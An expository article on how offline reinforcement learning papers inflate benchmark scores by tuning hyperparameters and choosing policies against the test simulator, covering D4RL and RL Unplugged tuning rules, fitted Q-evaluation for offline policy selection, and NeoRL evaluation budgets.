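# How hyperparameter tuning against the test environment inflates offline reinforcement learning results

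## Offline reinforcement learning and how picking the best run raises its score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes what follows, and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program learns a good rule for acting from a fixed set of logged experience, which people or other programs produced earlier, and does not interact with the environment during training. This is most attractive where experiments are expensive or can hurt someone. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples, and dates the field's rapid growth from the end of 2018.

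Published scores in this field nevertheless depend on a good deal of interaction with the environment. Researchers commonly choose an offline algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, by running trained policies in the same environment on which they then report results. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes this tuning as frequent, extensive and undocumented. Simple statistics explain most of its effect on a score, but understanding why researchers tune this way requires some background.

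### Learning from treatment records

Hospital records are a convenient example, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses. A patient's state at each step is their symptoms and the test results so far. The physician takes an action, such as ordering another test or starting a drug, and the patient moves to a new state. Each step also has a reward, a number that somebody has to define. A crude definition would give +1 when a patient goes home well, −1 when a patient dies, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, here one hospital stay. Many algorithms discount later rewards slightly, by a factor γ just below 1 per step. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state, and the aim is to find the one with the highest possible average return.

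An online algorithm would search for that policy by trying partly trained ones on patients, which is unacceptable. An offline algorithm learns from the log instead. Each entry $(s, a, r, s')$ holds a state, the action the physician chose, the reward, and the next state. The physicians' way of choosing actions is called the behaviour policy.

Copying the physicians would roughly reproduce their results. Offline RL is meant to improve on them, partly by separating good decisions from bad or merely lucky ones, and partly by combining pieces of different episodes. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot with logs of making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. The robot could plausibly learn from these logs to make a soup with onions and carrots, which it has never made.

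The trouble is that doing better than the log means doing something different from the log, and the log does not show what happens then. Most offline algorithms deal with this through a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and obeys the policy afterwards. Training repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

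The reward $r$ comes from the log, but $Q(s', \pi(s'))$ is the network's own estimate of the value of the action that the policy $\pi$ would take next. If no physician in the log ever gave that drug to such a patient, the data don't constrain the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Some of these unconstrained estimates are too high by chance, and a policy that seeks the highest estimate will choose those actions. An online learner would try the drug, see the patient do badly, and correct its estimate. Without that feedback, the error persists in offline learning, and each further update carries the inflated value back to earlier states.

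A policy can also drift, because one early mistake can put it in a state that the log does not cover, where nothing ensures that its next action is right either. Levine and colleagues illustrate this by assuming, generously, that every logged state comes with the correct action and that the policy errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like those in the log. Even then, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can visit new states with its own policy and get the correct actions there, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the second bound is about one mistake, while the first is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the episode has only 100 steps.

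### Imitation, pessimism and the weight between them

The simplest way to stay inside the data is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a policy to imitate the logged actions and ignores rewards. It needs no value function, so it avoids extrapolation error. BC is the standard baseline and can be hard to beat, though how well it can perform depends on how good the logged actions are.

Most offline RL algorithms are designed to improve on the logged behaviour while avoiding actions the log does not cover, a principle called pessimism. Prudencio and colleagues describe several versions. An algorithm can keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, learn a value function that deliberately underestimates, or train several models and penalise actions for which their predictions differ.

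How pessimistic should an algorithm be? The question is easiest to see in TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding one imitation term to TD3, an established online algorithm. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

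The term with $Q$ rewards actions that the value function rates highly, and the squared difference penalises distance from the logged action $a$. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the scale of the rewards from determining the balance between the two terms, which leaves a single number, $\alpha$, to set by hand. The algorithm becomes behaviour cloning as $\alpha$ approaches zero and ordinary TD3, with its extrapolation error, as $\alpha$ grows. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method because it expresses the field's central trade-off in one line.

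Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout and found their method fairly insensitive to the exact value. Values of 2 and 3 performed about the same, though scores fell on some tasks at 1 and at 4. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider search, with the weight written as a multiplier on the imitation term, so the original default becomes 1/2.5, or 0.4. The best value in that search ranged from 0.001 on some datasets to 0.4 on others. On a group of simulated running robots, one policy drawn at random from the TD3+BC search averaged 49.8 points, and the best of five averaged 67.8. On a set of maze tasks, the averages were 6.9 and 15.5.

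So the weight matters, and no single value suits every log. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) says the value must be pessimistic enough to stop overestimation from spreading but loose enough to let the policy improve on the data. That point is hard to find from the log alone. In supervised learning, a researcher would hold back part of the data and see which setting predicts it best. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that reinforcement learning has no general-purpose equivalent. Held-back hospital records, for example, show what happened after the physicians' choices, not what would happen after the policy's. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) methods estimate a policy's return from data that someone else's decisions produced, but choosing between policies with them remains hard, whereas running a policy in a simulator measures its return in minutes.

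### How a study arrives at its score

Offline RL researchers have simulators available because their benchmarks need them. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built simulators into *D4RL*, a widely used collection of tasks, because scoring a new policy on a real system means collecting new data there, which other groups cannot easily repeat. They considered off-policy evaluation (OPE) too unreliable to use instead. Each D4RL task therefore pairs a fixed dataset, typically about a million steps, with a simulator for the final test. The tasks include simulated robots that run (Gym-MuJoCo), a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and a robot hand that hammers nails and opens doors (Adroit).

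Returns on these tasks come in very different units, so papers convert them to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135. A policy with a return of 6,000 thus scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 50.6, and ten points correspond to roughly 1,240 units of return. For the running robots, the expert is an agent that learned online. For two other domains, it is the hand-written controller that collected the data, and for AntMaze, the expert score is an estimate of the highest possible score. Policies often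 beat the reference on the easier datasets and score above 100.

In a typical study, researchers take one dataset and choose $N$ configurations, each a complete setting of the algorithm's hyperparameters. They train a policy from each configuration, using only that dataset. They then run all $N$ policies in the simulator, a step called online evaluation, and report the best score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) say in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* that this way of reporting results is widespread and that many papers do not state $N$.

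*NeoRL* (2021), another benchmark, reports its tuning more openly than most. For each task, its researchers searched a range of hyperparameters, ran each final policy for 1,000 episodes, and selected the one with the highest average return. They also released the detailed results, from which Kurenkov and Kolesnikov counted 3 configurations for behaviour cloning on one task, 12 for several offline RL algorithms, and 30 for CQL, an algorithm that keeps its value estimates low for unfamiliar actions.

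Training in such a study is strictly offline. The choice of what to report is not, and Fu and colleagues warned in 2020 that the habit leads to over-optimistic expectations once somebody deploys the system where testing is impossible. (D4RL set rules against it, which fared poorly.)

### Two reasons why the best of many scores higher

Picking the best of $N$ policies raises the reported score in two ways, and the remedies for them differ.

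One reason the score rises is the access effect. Some configurations are better than others, and a researcher who can test them all will usually end up with a good one. The gain is real, because the chosen policy would keep performing well if deployed in that environment. But it comes from the testing, so a hospital that cannot try twenty treatment policies on its patients would not get it.

The other effect is noise. A measured score depends partly on luck in the episodes, such as an easy starting position, and on the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. The highest of several noisy scores usually comes from a policy that was both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over. This part of the gain is therefore not a real improvement, whether or not a simulator is available. The same statistical effect occurs inside the algorithm, where a policy that chooses the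 highest of many uncertain value estimates tends to choose an overestimate.

An illustrative calculation shows the sizes involved. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the true scores of an algorithm's configurations follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and that each measurement adds independent noise with a standard error of 5. The measured scores then spread more widely than the true ones, with a standard deviation of

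$$\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2.$$

The expected maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 11.2, a study that tries 20 configurations and reports the best score will report, on average, 60 + 1.87 × 11.2, or about 80.9.

True differences between the policies account for 100 of the 125 units of variance in the measured scores, so on average 80% of the winner's lead over the mean is real. The winner leads by 20.9 points, of which 16.7 are real, so its true score is about 76.7. Picking one of the 20 policies at random would give an average score of 60. The access effect is therefore 16.7 points and the noise effect is 4.2.

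The number of configurations changes all of these figures, as the same calculation shows for other values of $N$:

| Configurations tried | Reported best | True score of the winner | Access effect | Noise effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 80.9 | 76.7 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 82.8 | 78.3 | 18.3 | 4.6 |

Suppose two papers test the same algorithm under different names, and one searches 30 configurations while the other searches 5. The first reports 82.8 and the second 73.0. Readers would take this difference of almost 10 points for progress, since papers in the field announce smaller improvements. The first paper's policy is in fact better by about 8 points, but that doesn't show that its algorithm is better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats an equal number of configurations for every algorithm as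 the minimum for a fair comparison. NeoRL's counts of 3 and 30 are further apart than the 5 and 30 in this example, and later work found that rankings can reverse with the number of policies tried.

Real scores do not follow the normal distribution assumed in the example. Many tasks have a ceiling near 100, which shrinks the gain from further search. A bad configuration can also fail completely and score close to 0, and a long tail of such failures makes a blind pick look worse. A blind pick is already a harsh comparison, since a sensible user would start from published defaults. Both effects should still point in the same direction, but their sizes have to be measured.

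Tarasov and colleagues provide a fairly clean estimate of the access effect. They ran TD3+BC with its original hyperparameters and again after a search over the weight, and scored both on seeds not used in the search. A configuration that did well in the search by luck has no advantage on fresh seeds, so the remaining gain should come mostly from access to the simulator. The average over all D4RL domains rose from 52.2 to 58.3. Most of the gain came from the running robots (63.4 to 71.8) and the mazes (18.5 to 27.9), while the robot hand's score barely changed (52.3 to 53.5). TD3+BC's designers had already chosen the default with some care, so six points probably underestimates how much a simulator would help someone starting from nothing.

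The noise effect varies more from case to case. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari games, says the effect grows with more candidates, fewer or shorter test episodes, and more variable performance. Offline RL is prone to variable performance. Fujimoto and Gu ran finished policies for ten episodes each and found that the worst episode often fell far below the average for every offline algorithm they examined, whereas policies trained online were steady. Random seeds add further variation. In one experiment on Acrobot, a small simulated task, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that the best configurations from an automatic search performed more than four times worse on new seeds. That was online RL and an extreme case, but it shows that a winning score can be a poor guide to performance on new seeds when it comes from the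 same seeds used in the search.

More precise measurement reduces the noise effect but not the access effect. If the researchers in the example used enough seeds and episodes to halve the standard error to 2.5, the reported best score would fall to 79.2, and the winner's true score would rise to 78.1 because the researchers would pick better configurations. The noise effect would drop from 4.2 points to 1.1, while the access effect would grow. Retraining the winner on new seeds, as Tarasov and colleagues did with four seeds for tuning and ten others for reporting, gives an unbiased score for the chosen configuration. But somebody still used a simulator to choose it, so a paper can follow good statistical practice in every respect and leave the hospital's question unanswered.

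### Other ways for test results to reach a method

Searching over configurations is the most visible way to use the test environment, and a paper can at least report the number of configurations tried. Three other ways are easier to miss.

Training produces a series of policies, and the last is not always the best. Fujimoto and Gu trained for a million steps, evaluated the policy in the test environment every 5,000 steps, or 200 times per run, and found that the performance of offline policies still fluctuated strongly near the end. They reported the average of the last ten evaluations. A paper that instead reports the highest score from such a run has picked the best of up to 200 candidates, even if it never changed a hyperparameter. This practice is called online model selection. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports scores chosen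 this way alongside a running average over ten consecutive checkpoints, and describes the average as the more realistic measure.

Researchers can choose a checkpoint without the simulator. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did so for its main results, using only the imitation loss during training. It noted that a small amount of online interaction gave even better scores, another example of access to the environment raising results. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) was more pessimistic, arguing that without an offline equivalent of early stopping, a user has to stop training at an arbitrary point and deploy the resulting policy. It therefore pooled the evaluations from the last tenth of training and reported the tenth percentile instead of the mean.

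Benchmark tables usually average over many datasets, and a paper may tune the configuration separately for each. The earlier invented numbers can show the effect with nine datasets and 20 configurations, if we assume for simplicity that a configuration's scores on different datasets are independent. Choosing the best configuration for each dataset gives a reported average of 80.9. Choosing the one configuration with the best average over all nine gives about 67.0, because its strengths on some datasets and weaknesses on others cancel out. If the same configuration were best on every dataset, the two averages would be nearly equal. Real algorithms fall between these two cases, and the 400-fold range in the best weight for TD3+BC suggests that for some of them the best configuration varies greatly between datasets.

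Tuning separately for each task is also more exposed to noise. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with DQN, a standard online algorithm, on a group of small control tasks. It used 250 runs of every configuration to find the true best ones, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate ordinary experiments. With ten or fewer seeds, the choice made separately for each task fell short of the true best by several times as much as a single choice for all tasks did. Jackson and colleagues raise a different objection, that an algorithm with new hyperparameter values or ranges for every task is in effect a new method for every task. They propose defining a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, the same on all datasets.

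Researchers can also tune an algorithm to the test environment while designing it, because they choose details such as network depth, learning rates and a bonus added to every reward by seeing what works. Fujimoto and Gu took CQL and Fisher-BRC, two of the strongest algorithms of their time, and removed the changes that had little to do with each algorithm's central idea. Performance dropped significantly on many tasks. Neither original paper mentioned separate tasks for development, so Fujimoto and Gu could only assume that the designers had made these changes with the D4RL test datasets in mind. They added that the changes might also work elsewhere, but there was no evidence to show whether they did.

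An algorithm's code sometimes includes knowledge of the test environment. Several algorithms learn a model of the environment from the log and train the policy inside that model. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier implementations copied the rule for when an episode ends, such as when a robot has fallen over, directly from the simulator. A hospital has no equivalent code to copy. Jackson and colleagues kept the copied rule in their own versions so that scores would stay comparable, but urged others to stop using it.

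This last route is the hardest to correct for because it leaves no record of how many variants were tried. A paper may report one configuration, used on every dataset and evaluated at the final checkpoint with fresh seeds, after its authors spent a year discarding every variant that scored badly and did not do the same for the baselines. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the designer's curse and recommends spending extra effort on the baselines, even at the risk of giving them a small advantage.

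## 2020: benchmark rules on tuning and the first study of selection without the environment

Two benchmarks released in 2020, D4RL by Fu and colleagues and *RL Unplugged* by Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain, had a rule that researchers should tune an algorithm on some tasks and report its scores on others. Many researchers used such data without following the rule, and some of their reasons are worth considering. The first large study of choosing among trained policies from logged data alone, as a hospital would have to do, also appeared that year.

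### What the two benchmarks contain

Before D4RL, most offline datasets came from the training runs of online agents. Fu and colleagues wanted data closer to what real systems record, so their 42 tasks use several kinds of data. For three running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and the "medium" dataset from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything an agent experienced while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" adds expert runs to weaker ones. For the robot hand, one dataset per task contains just 25 human demonstrations, or between 5,000 and about 11,000 steps. In the mazes, a planner steered the robot towards various goals, so a policy has to join pieces of several routes to reach its own goal. Other tasks involve a robot arm in a kitchen, road traffic, and a car that drives using camera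 images.

RL Unplugged keeps to data from online agents but includes tasks that D4RL lacks. It has 46 Atari games, each with five runs of 50 million transitions, and nine control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In seven locomotion tasks, a humanoid or virtual rodent sees through a camera on its body. For the control and locomotion tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues recorded whole training runs and discarded two thirds of the successful episodes so that the data would not contain too many good examples. The last group of tasks adds problems found in real systems, such as delayed actions and changing conditions.

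### Tune on some tasks, report on others

| Domain | Tuning allowed on | Report without tuning on |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running robots | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Hopper, Ant |
| D4RL, robot hand | pen, door | hammer, relocate |
| D4RL, mazes | the standard mazes | separate evaluation versions |
| RL Unplugged, Control Suite | 5 tasks | 4 tasks |
| RL Unplugged, locomotion | 4 tasks | 3 tasks |
| RL Unplugged, Atari | 9 games | 37 games |
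| RL Unplugged, real-world suite | all tasks | none |

The D4RL paper made its own rule hard to follow. Its full list of datasets and its tables of baseline scores omit Ant and the evaluation mazes, and the kitchen, traffic and driving tasks have no split. The score tables list HalfCheetah and Walker2d next to Hopper without marking that only Hopper is for reporting. The split is in an appendix. Two years later, Prudencio and colleagues wrote in their survey that D4RL does not impose a particular evaluation protocol. This was strictly correct, since Fu and colleagues only recommended the split, but the survey does not mention that recommendation.

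Gulcehre and colleagues wanted two kinds of score. On the tuning tasks, researchers may run every trained policy in the environment and report the best (online policy selection). On the remaining tasks, they must choose a policy without running any in the environment. Gulcehre and colleagues did not prescribe a method for this and invited others to find good ones. Their own approach, which they call naive, is to take the configuration with the best average score over a domain's tuning tasks and apply it unchanged to the domain's other tasks. D4RL's rule is much the same.

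On Atari, DQN's score dropped significantly on the 37 games where nobody had tuned it. Two other algorithms, REM and IQN, showed no such drop, so harder games probably don't fully explain DQN's result. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that DQN is not very robust to the choice of hyperparameters.

The rule assumes that a configuration that works on one task will work on a related one. How safe is that? Tarasov and colleagues later published the best weight on TD3+BC's imitation term for each dataset, which makes a rough check possible:

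| Dataset | HalfCheetah (tuning) | Walker2d (tuning) | Hopper (reporting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| medium | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| medium-replay | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| medium-expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On medium-expert data, a researcher who followed D4RL's rule would have found the right weight for Hopper. On random data, tuning on either of the robots the rule allows would have given a weight 400 times too small. The rule looks more reliable for the robot hand, whose best weights are all either 0.1 or 0.4. These values are only a guide, because the search was noisy and neighbouring weights can score about the same. Still, a score obtained under the rule could fall well below one tuned on the test environment, and a researcher who was alone in following it would look worse than those who did not. A hospital could follow the rule only if it had a simulator for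 a similar problem.

### What algorithm papers did

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (CQL, 2020) appeared two months after D4RL, and three of its four authors had also worked on D4RL. It nevertheless reports scores for all three running robots, all four robot-hand tasks and the standard mazes without separating tuning tasks from evaluation tasks.

Its appendix is unusually open about how the researchers tuned the method. They set one hyperparameter, a threshold that controls the strength of CQL's pessimism, by checking the value estimates on logged data, which a hospital could also do without testing policies on patients. At a threshold of 2, some estimates fell to around minus a million. At 10, some rose above a million on datasets of human demonstrations. No plausible return is that large, so the researchers chose 5 for those datasets and 10 for the running robots.

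The researchers note beside the threshold that none of these selections required online evaluation. That is true of the threshold, but hardly of everything else in the appendix. They chose a policy learning rate of 0.00003 because it performed well almost everywhere, while 0.0001 seemed better on some tasks, including one Hopper dataset, but did badly on human demonstrations. They also compared a fixed penalty with one that adjusts during training. In one AntMaze task, the adjusting version reached the goal in 53% of episodes and the fixed one in 21%. They used the adjusting version for the main results.

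*MOPO* (2020) trains a policy inside a learned model of the environment and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. The theory prescribes a weight for the penalty, but it assumes a reliable estimate of the model's error, and MOPO has only a heuristic one. The paper therefore leaves the weight as a "user-chosen hyperparameter", which should be larger if the heuristic underestimates the error and smaller if it overestimates it. It reports results on 12 datasets covering all three running robots, again with no split. The CQL and MOPO papers took most of their baseline scores for these robots from the D4RL paper, where Fu and colleagues had run the older algorithms with default settings wherever possible. Those baselines therefore had little or no tuning, regardless of how much the new algorithms received.

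Fujimoto and Gu criticized CQL, but they used Hopper, one of the robots D4RL had set aside for reporting results, to choose the weight in their own method, TD3+BC. However, they used the same value for every dataset.

*Improving TD3-BC* copied this procedure and shows how it can fail. It tested five values of a parameter that weakens the pull towards logged actions on two Hopper datasets, and chose the value 5 for all the others. Scores improved on most datasets but became significantly worse on three. For those three, it tried lower values, found that anything above 1 still did worse than the baseline, and settled on 1. The paper's explanation, that the value function could not judge actions so far from the data, is sensible. But only the simulator revealed which datasets needed the correction, so a hospital without one would have deployed the value 5.

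By 2022, tuning online was an acknowledged convention. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) says that access to the environment should be restricted at every stage, including hyperparameter selection. But it also says that it tuned online, as did four earlier papers it lists, including TD3+BC, and it calls on the whole community to standardise its protocol.

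### The case for reporting the best tuned score

Researchers tune against the environment partly because it is convenient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) acknowledges that access to the environment is usually unavailable in practice, but assumes it anyway because off-policy evaluation would add complexity. A benchmark comes with a simulator that is easy to run. The problems it represents usually don't, and anyone who had such a simulator for their problem could train online instead.

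Gulcehre and colleagues make a better argument. An offline system has to learn policies and then choose one, and a poor final score could come from either step. Running every policy and reporting the best removes the second step from the comparison, so the score measures how good a policy the learning algorithm can produce. As selection methods improve, real performance should approach this best score. The score is also relevant to users who can run some tests before deployment, as a robotics team often can.

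This is a fair defence of reporting the best score, provided readers know it is an upper limit. But the limit rises with the number of configurations tried, and Gulcehre and colleagues themselves warn that the practice favours methods with more hyperparameters over more robust ones. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of configurations, which is why Kurenkov and Kolesnikov later proposed plotting performance against that number. A high limit also does not show that anyone can find the policy that reaches it. The defence depends on selection from logged data continuing to improve, and in 2020 there was little evidence for or against that.

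### Ranking policies with fitted Q-evaluation

Fu and colleagues had supported their doubts about off-policy evaluation by citing a 2017 ad-placement competition in which the estimates varied so much, despite an enormous dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) addressed the easier problem of choosing a policy, which does not require an accurate estimate of its return. For example, if every estimate is 30 points too high, the best policy still ranks first.

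They proposed a three-step workflow. A researcher trains policies from many configurations, uses logged data to give each policy a score for how good it should be, and runs the top $k$ in the real environment.

The obvious number is the value function that the offline algorithm has already learned, averaged over the states in which episodes start. Paine and colleagues compared this with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns a new value function for the finished policy. The researcher freezes the policy $\pi$ and starts with a fresh network $Q$. Each training step draws a batch of entries $(s, a, r, s')$ from the log and computes a regression target for each:

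$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', \pi(s')).$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the targets from shifting at every step. The step then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. After many such steps (250,000 in this study), the estimate for the policy is the average value of its first action over the $n$ starting states in the log:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q\big(s_0^{(i)}, \pi(s_0^{(i)})\big).$$

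The target has the same form as in offline training, so extrapolation errors can still occur and spread. But the policy is fixed, so it does not shift toward actions whose values are overestimated.

This should work best for policies that stay near the logged actions, because the log contains outcomes for most of what they do. Suppose that in a hospital's records many patients received a drug on day one, some continued it on day two, and 80% of those who continued recovered, for a reward of 1. If the policy would also continue the drug, its estimated value on day two settles near 0.8, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target for day one is about 0.79. If the policy would instead switch on day two to a drug that no patient in the records received, the target for day one is 0.99 times a guess, and a long stay can contain many such guesses.

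### Measuring a good choice

Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes to get its actual value, and used these values only to judge the selection methods. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the actual values. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The other main measure is regret at $k$. If $V_i$ is the actual value of policy $i$, and $T_k$ is the set of $k$ policies with the highest estimates, then

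$$\text{regret@}k = \max_i V_i - \max_{i \in T_k} V_i.$$

Suppose four policies have actual values of 70, 66, 50 and 20, and the estimates rank the policy with value 50 first and the one with value 66 second. Regret at 1 is 20 points, because the researcher deploys the policy with value 50 when the best has value 70. Regret at 2 is 4, because running the top two reveals the one with value 66. The measure thus describes a user who can test a few policies online. At $k = 1$ that user chooses a policy from the log alone, but at $k = 5$, the value in the study's main results, a hospital would have to try five policies on patients.

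### What the experiment found

The study used ten simulated tasks, four of them from the Control Suite. In another four, a robot arm manipulated objects that it observed only through cameras, and it received a reward only for success. In the last two, a humanoid with 56 controllable joint movements ran through obstacle courses, guided by a camera on its body. The datasets ranged from 100 to 16,000 episodes.

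Paine and colleagues chose three algorithms, behaviour cloning, CRR (critic regularised regression) and D4PG, which learn value functions in the same way and differ only in how they update the policy. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. CRR also imitates them but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. D4PG, originally an online algorithm, updates the policy towards the actions that its value function rates highest, with nothing to keep it close to the data. For each task, they trained 64 policies with behaviour cloning, 128 with CRR and 64 with D4PG. They varied network size, depth, learning rate and length of training, plus one setting specific to CRR.

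The value functions from training overestimated performance on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, choosing the algorithm with the highest estimated value would have selected D4PG, which actually performed worst.

FQE reduced the overestimation substantially for all three algorithms. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks. Regret at 5 was low for both on all tasks and often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, FQE still overestimated significantly and the rank correlation was quite low. These errors also worsened the ranking when Paine and colleagues pooled the policies of all three algorithms.

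Paine and colleagues also tried other ways of summarising a value function. Averaging over all logged states did slightly worse than averaging over starting states. The temporal-difference error, which measures how far a value function is from satisfying its own regression targets, did poorly. It describes the quality of the value function more than the quality of the policy, though it might seem the natural counterpart of a validation loss in supervised learning. An older statistic, which checks whether actions in successful episodes receive higher values than actions in general, did worse than the starting-state average on nearly all tasks, even though they used whichever definition of success suited it best. Their workshop paper, *Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also reports that CRR with FQE worked significantly better than the closest equivalent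 of that earlier approach.

The study concluded that researchers can choose policies well without the environment, even on difficult tasks, if they use an algorithm that stays near the data, re-estimate values with FQE, and rank policies by their average estimated value at the starting states.

### How far the optimism holds

Some of the success may come from how widely the candidates varied. Their learning rates differed by a factor of 100 and their layer sizes by a factor of 16, and Paine and colleagues deliberately sought a broad range of performance. Telling good policies from broken ones is easier than ranking the good ones. Paine and colleagues also compared regret at 5 with the regret of the median policy, which is a lenient standard because the best of five policies picked at random from 64 would rank about 11th on average.

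Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) raise several further objections in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a competing method. They note that FQE substantially overestimated values in several domains and gave no sign of when its estimates were unreliable. The original paper reports the overestimation, which matters less for ranking policies than for predicting their performance. It would be a serious problem for a hospital that wants to know whether the chosen policy will do better than its physicians. The lack of a warning is more serious, since FQE produced an estimate for D4PG on the humanoid tasks as it did elsewhere, and only the simulator showed that the estimate was wrong.

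Fellows and colleagues also say that FQE's hyperparameters required online tuning, so the procedure was not fully offline, but this seems too strong as a description of the experiment. Paine and colleagues took their settings from an existing CRR implementation and used them on all tasks. They examined only the number of training steps in detail, and found that it made little difference on the Control Suite except in one case where the estimates eventually diverged. They wrote that how to tune the other settings remained an open problem.

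The complaint still has some merit. The paper that introduced CRR used the same robot-arm datasets, so CRR's default settings may already have suited some of these tasks. More importantly, Paine and colleagues chose their recommended combination of algorithm, estimator and statistic by comparing the options against actual values in the ten environments, and they reported no test of it on new tasks. There are good reasons to expect it to work elsewhere, but a hospital that adopted it would be relying on a choice made using simulators of other tasks.

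The three algorithms are also a narrow sample that newer ones have since overtaken, an objection Fellows and colleagues take from Jackson and colleagues. In many of those newer algorithms, the hardest hyperparameter to choose is the strength of pessimism. Weak pessimism produces policies that stray far from the data. FQE is most likely to overestimate the values of these policies, so its errors should favour the riskiest candidates. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* reports a small relevant check, comparing four settings of a coefficient that controls how cautiously the algorithm estimates values. FQE picked the same setting as online evaluation on four of six tasks, while random guessing would match on one or two.

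## 2021 and 2022: rankings that depend on how many policies are tried

A user who cannot fully trust selection from logged data may still be able to try a few policies. A robotics team might test ten in a week, and a hospital might get permission to try one or two. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that the best choice of algorithm often depends on this number. An algorithm that wins when researchers can test 30 policies may lose when they can test only two. Their clearest example needed no new training, because *NeoRL* had released a score for each policy.

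### NeoRL's data and scores

The NeoRL team had applied reinforcement learning to recommender systems, sales promotion and industrial control, where the policy in use rarely tries new actions, and wanted a benchmark with the same kind of data. For each environment, the team trained an agent online, saved policies that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return, and used them to generate datasets of 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes. In most environments, it also added random noise to one action in five to imitate human error.

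This noise lowers the average return in the log below what the policy achieves without it. On Hopper, the best of the three levels averages a return of 2,294 without noise and 1,551 with it. An algorithm can therefore beat the average return in the log and still do worse than the policy a company already uses. Behaviour cloning handles such data well because imitating many noisy actions roughly averages the noise away. The first version of *NeoRL* compared six other methods with behaviour cloning on 51 tasks, and they did no better in 153 of the 306 comparisons. Only CQL was significantly better than behaviour cloning across all the tasks.

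These results come from using the simulator to choose the best policy for each task. The published version of *NeoRL* treats them as an upper bound and says that real projects train many policies but may deploy only one or two. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used the released scores to work out what each algorithm would have achieved with fewer tries.

### The expected best of a few policies

Suppose researchers train $N$ policies and run $B$ of them in the test environment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov call $B$ the online evaluation budget. Researchers usually report results with $B = N$, while tuning on other tasks, as D4RL and RL Unplugged recommend, sets $B = 1$ on the test task. Many users have a budget between these two, depending on their equipment, time and tolerance for failure. Some researchers had already compared algorithms at a fixed budget of four, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that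 a single budget is not enough, because the ranking may change at smaller or larger budgets.

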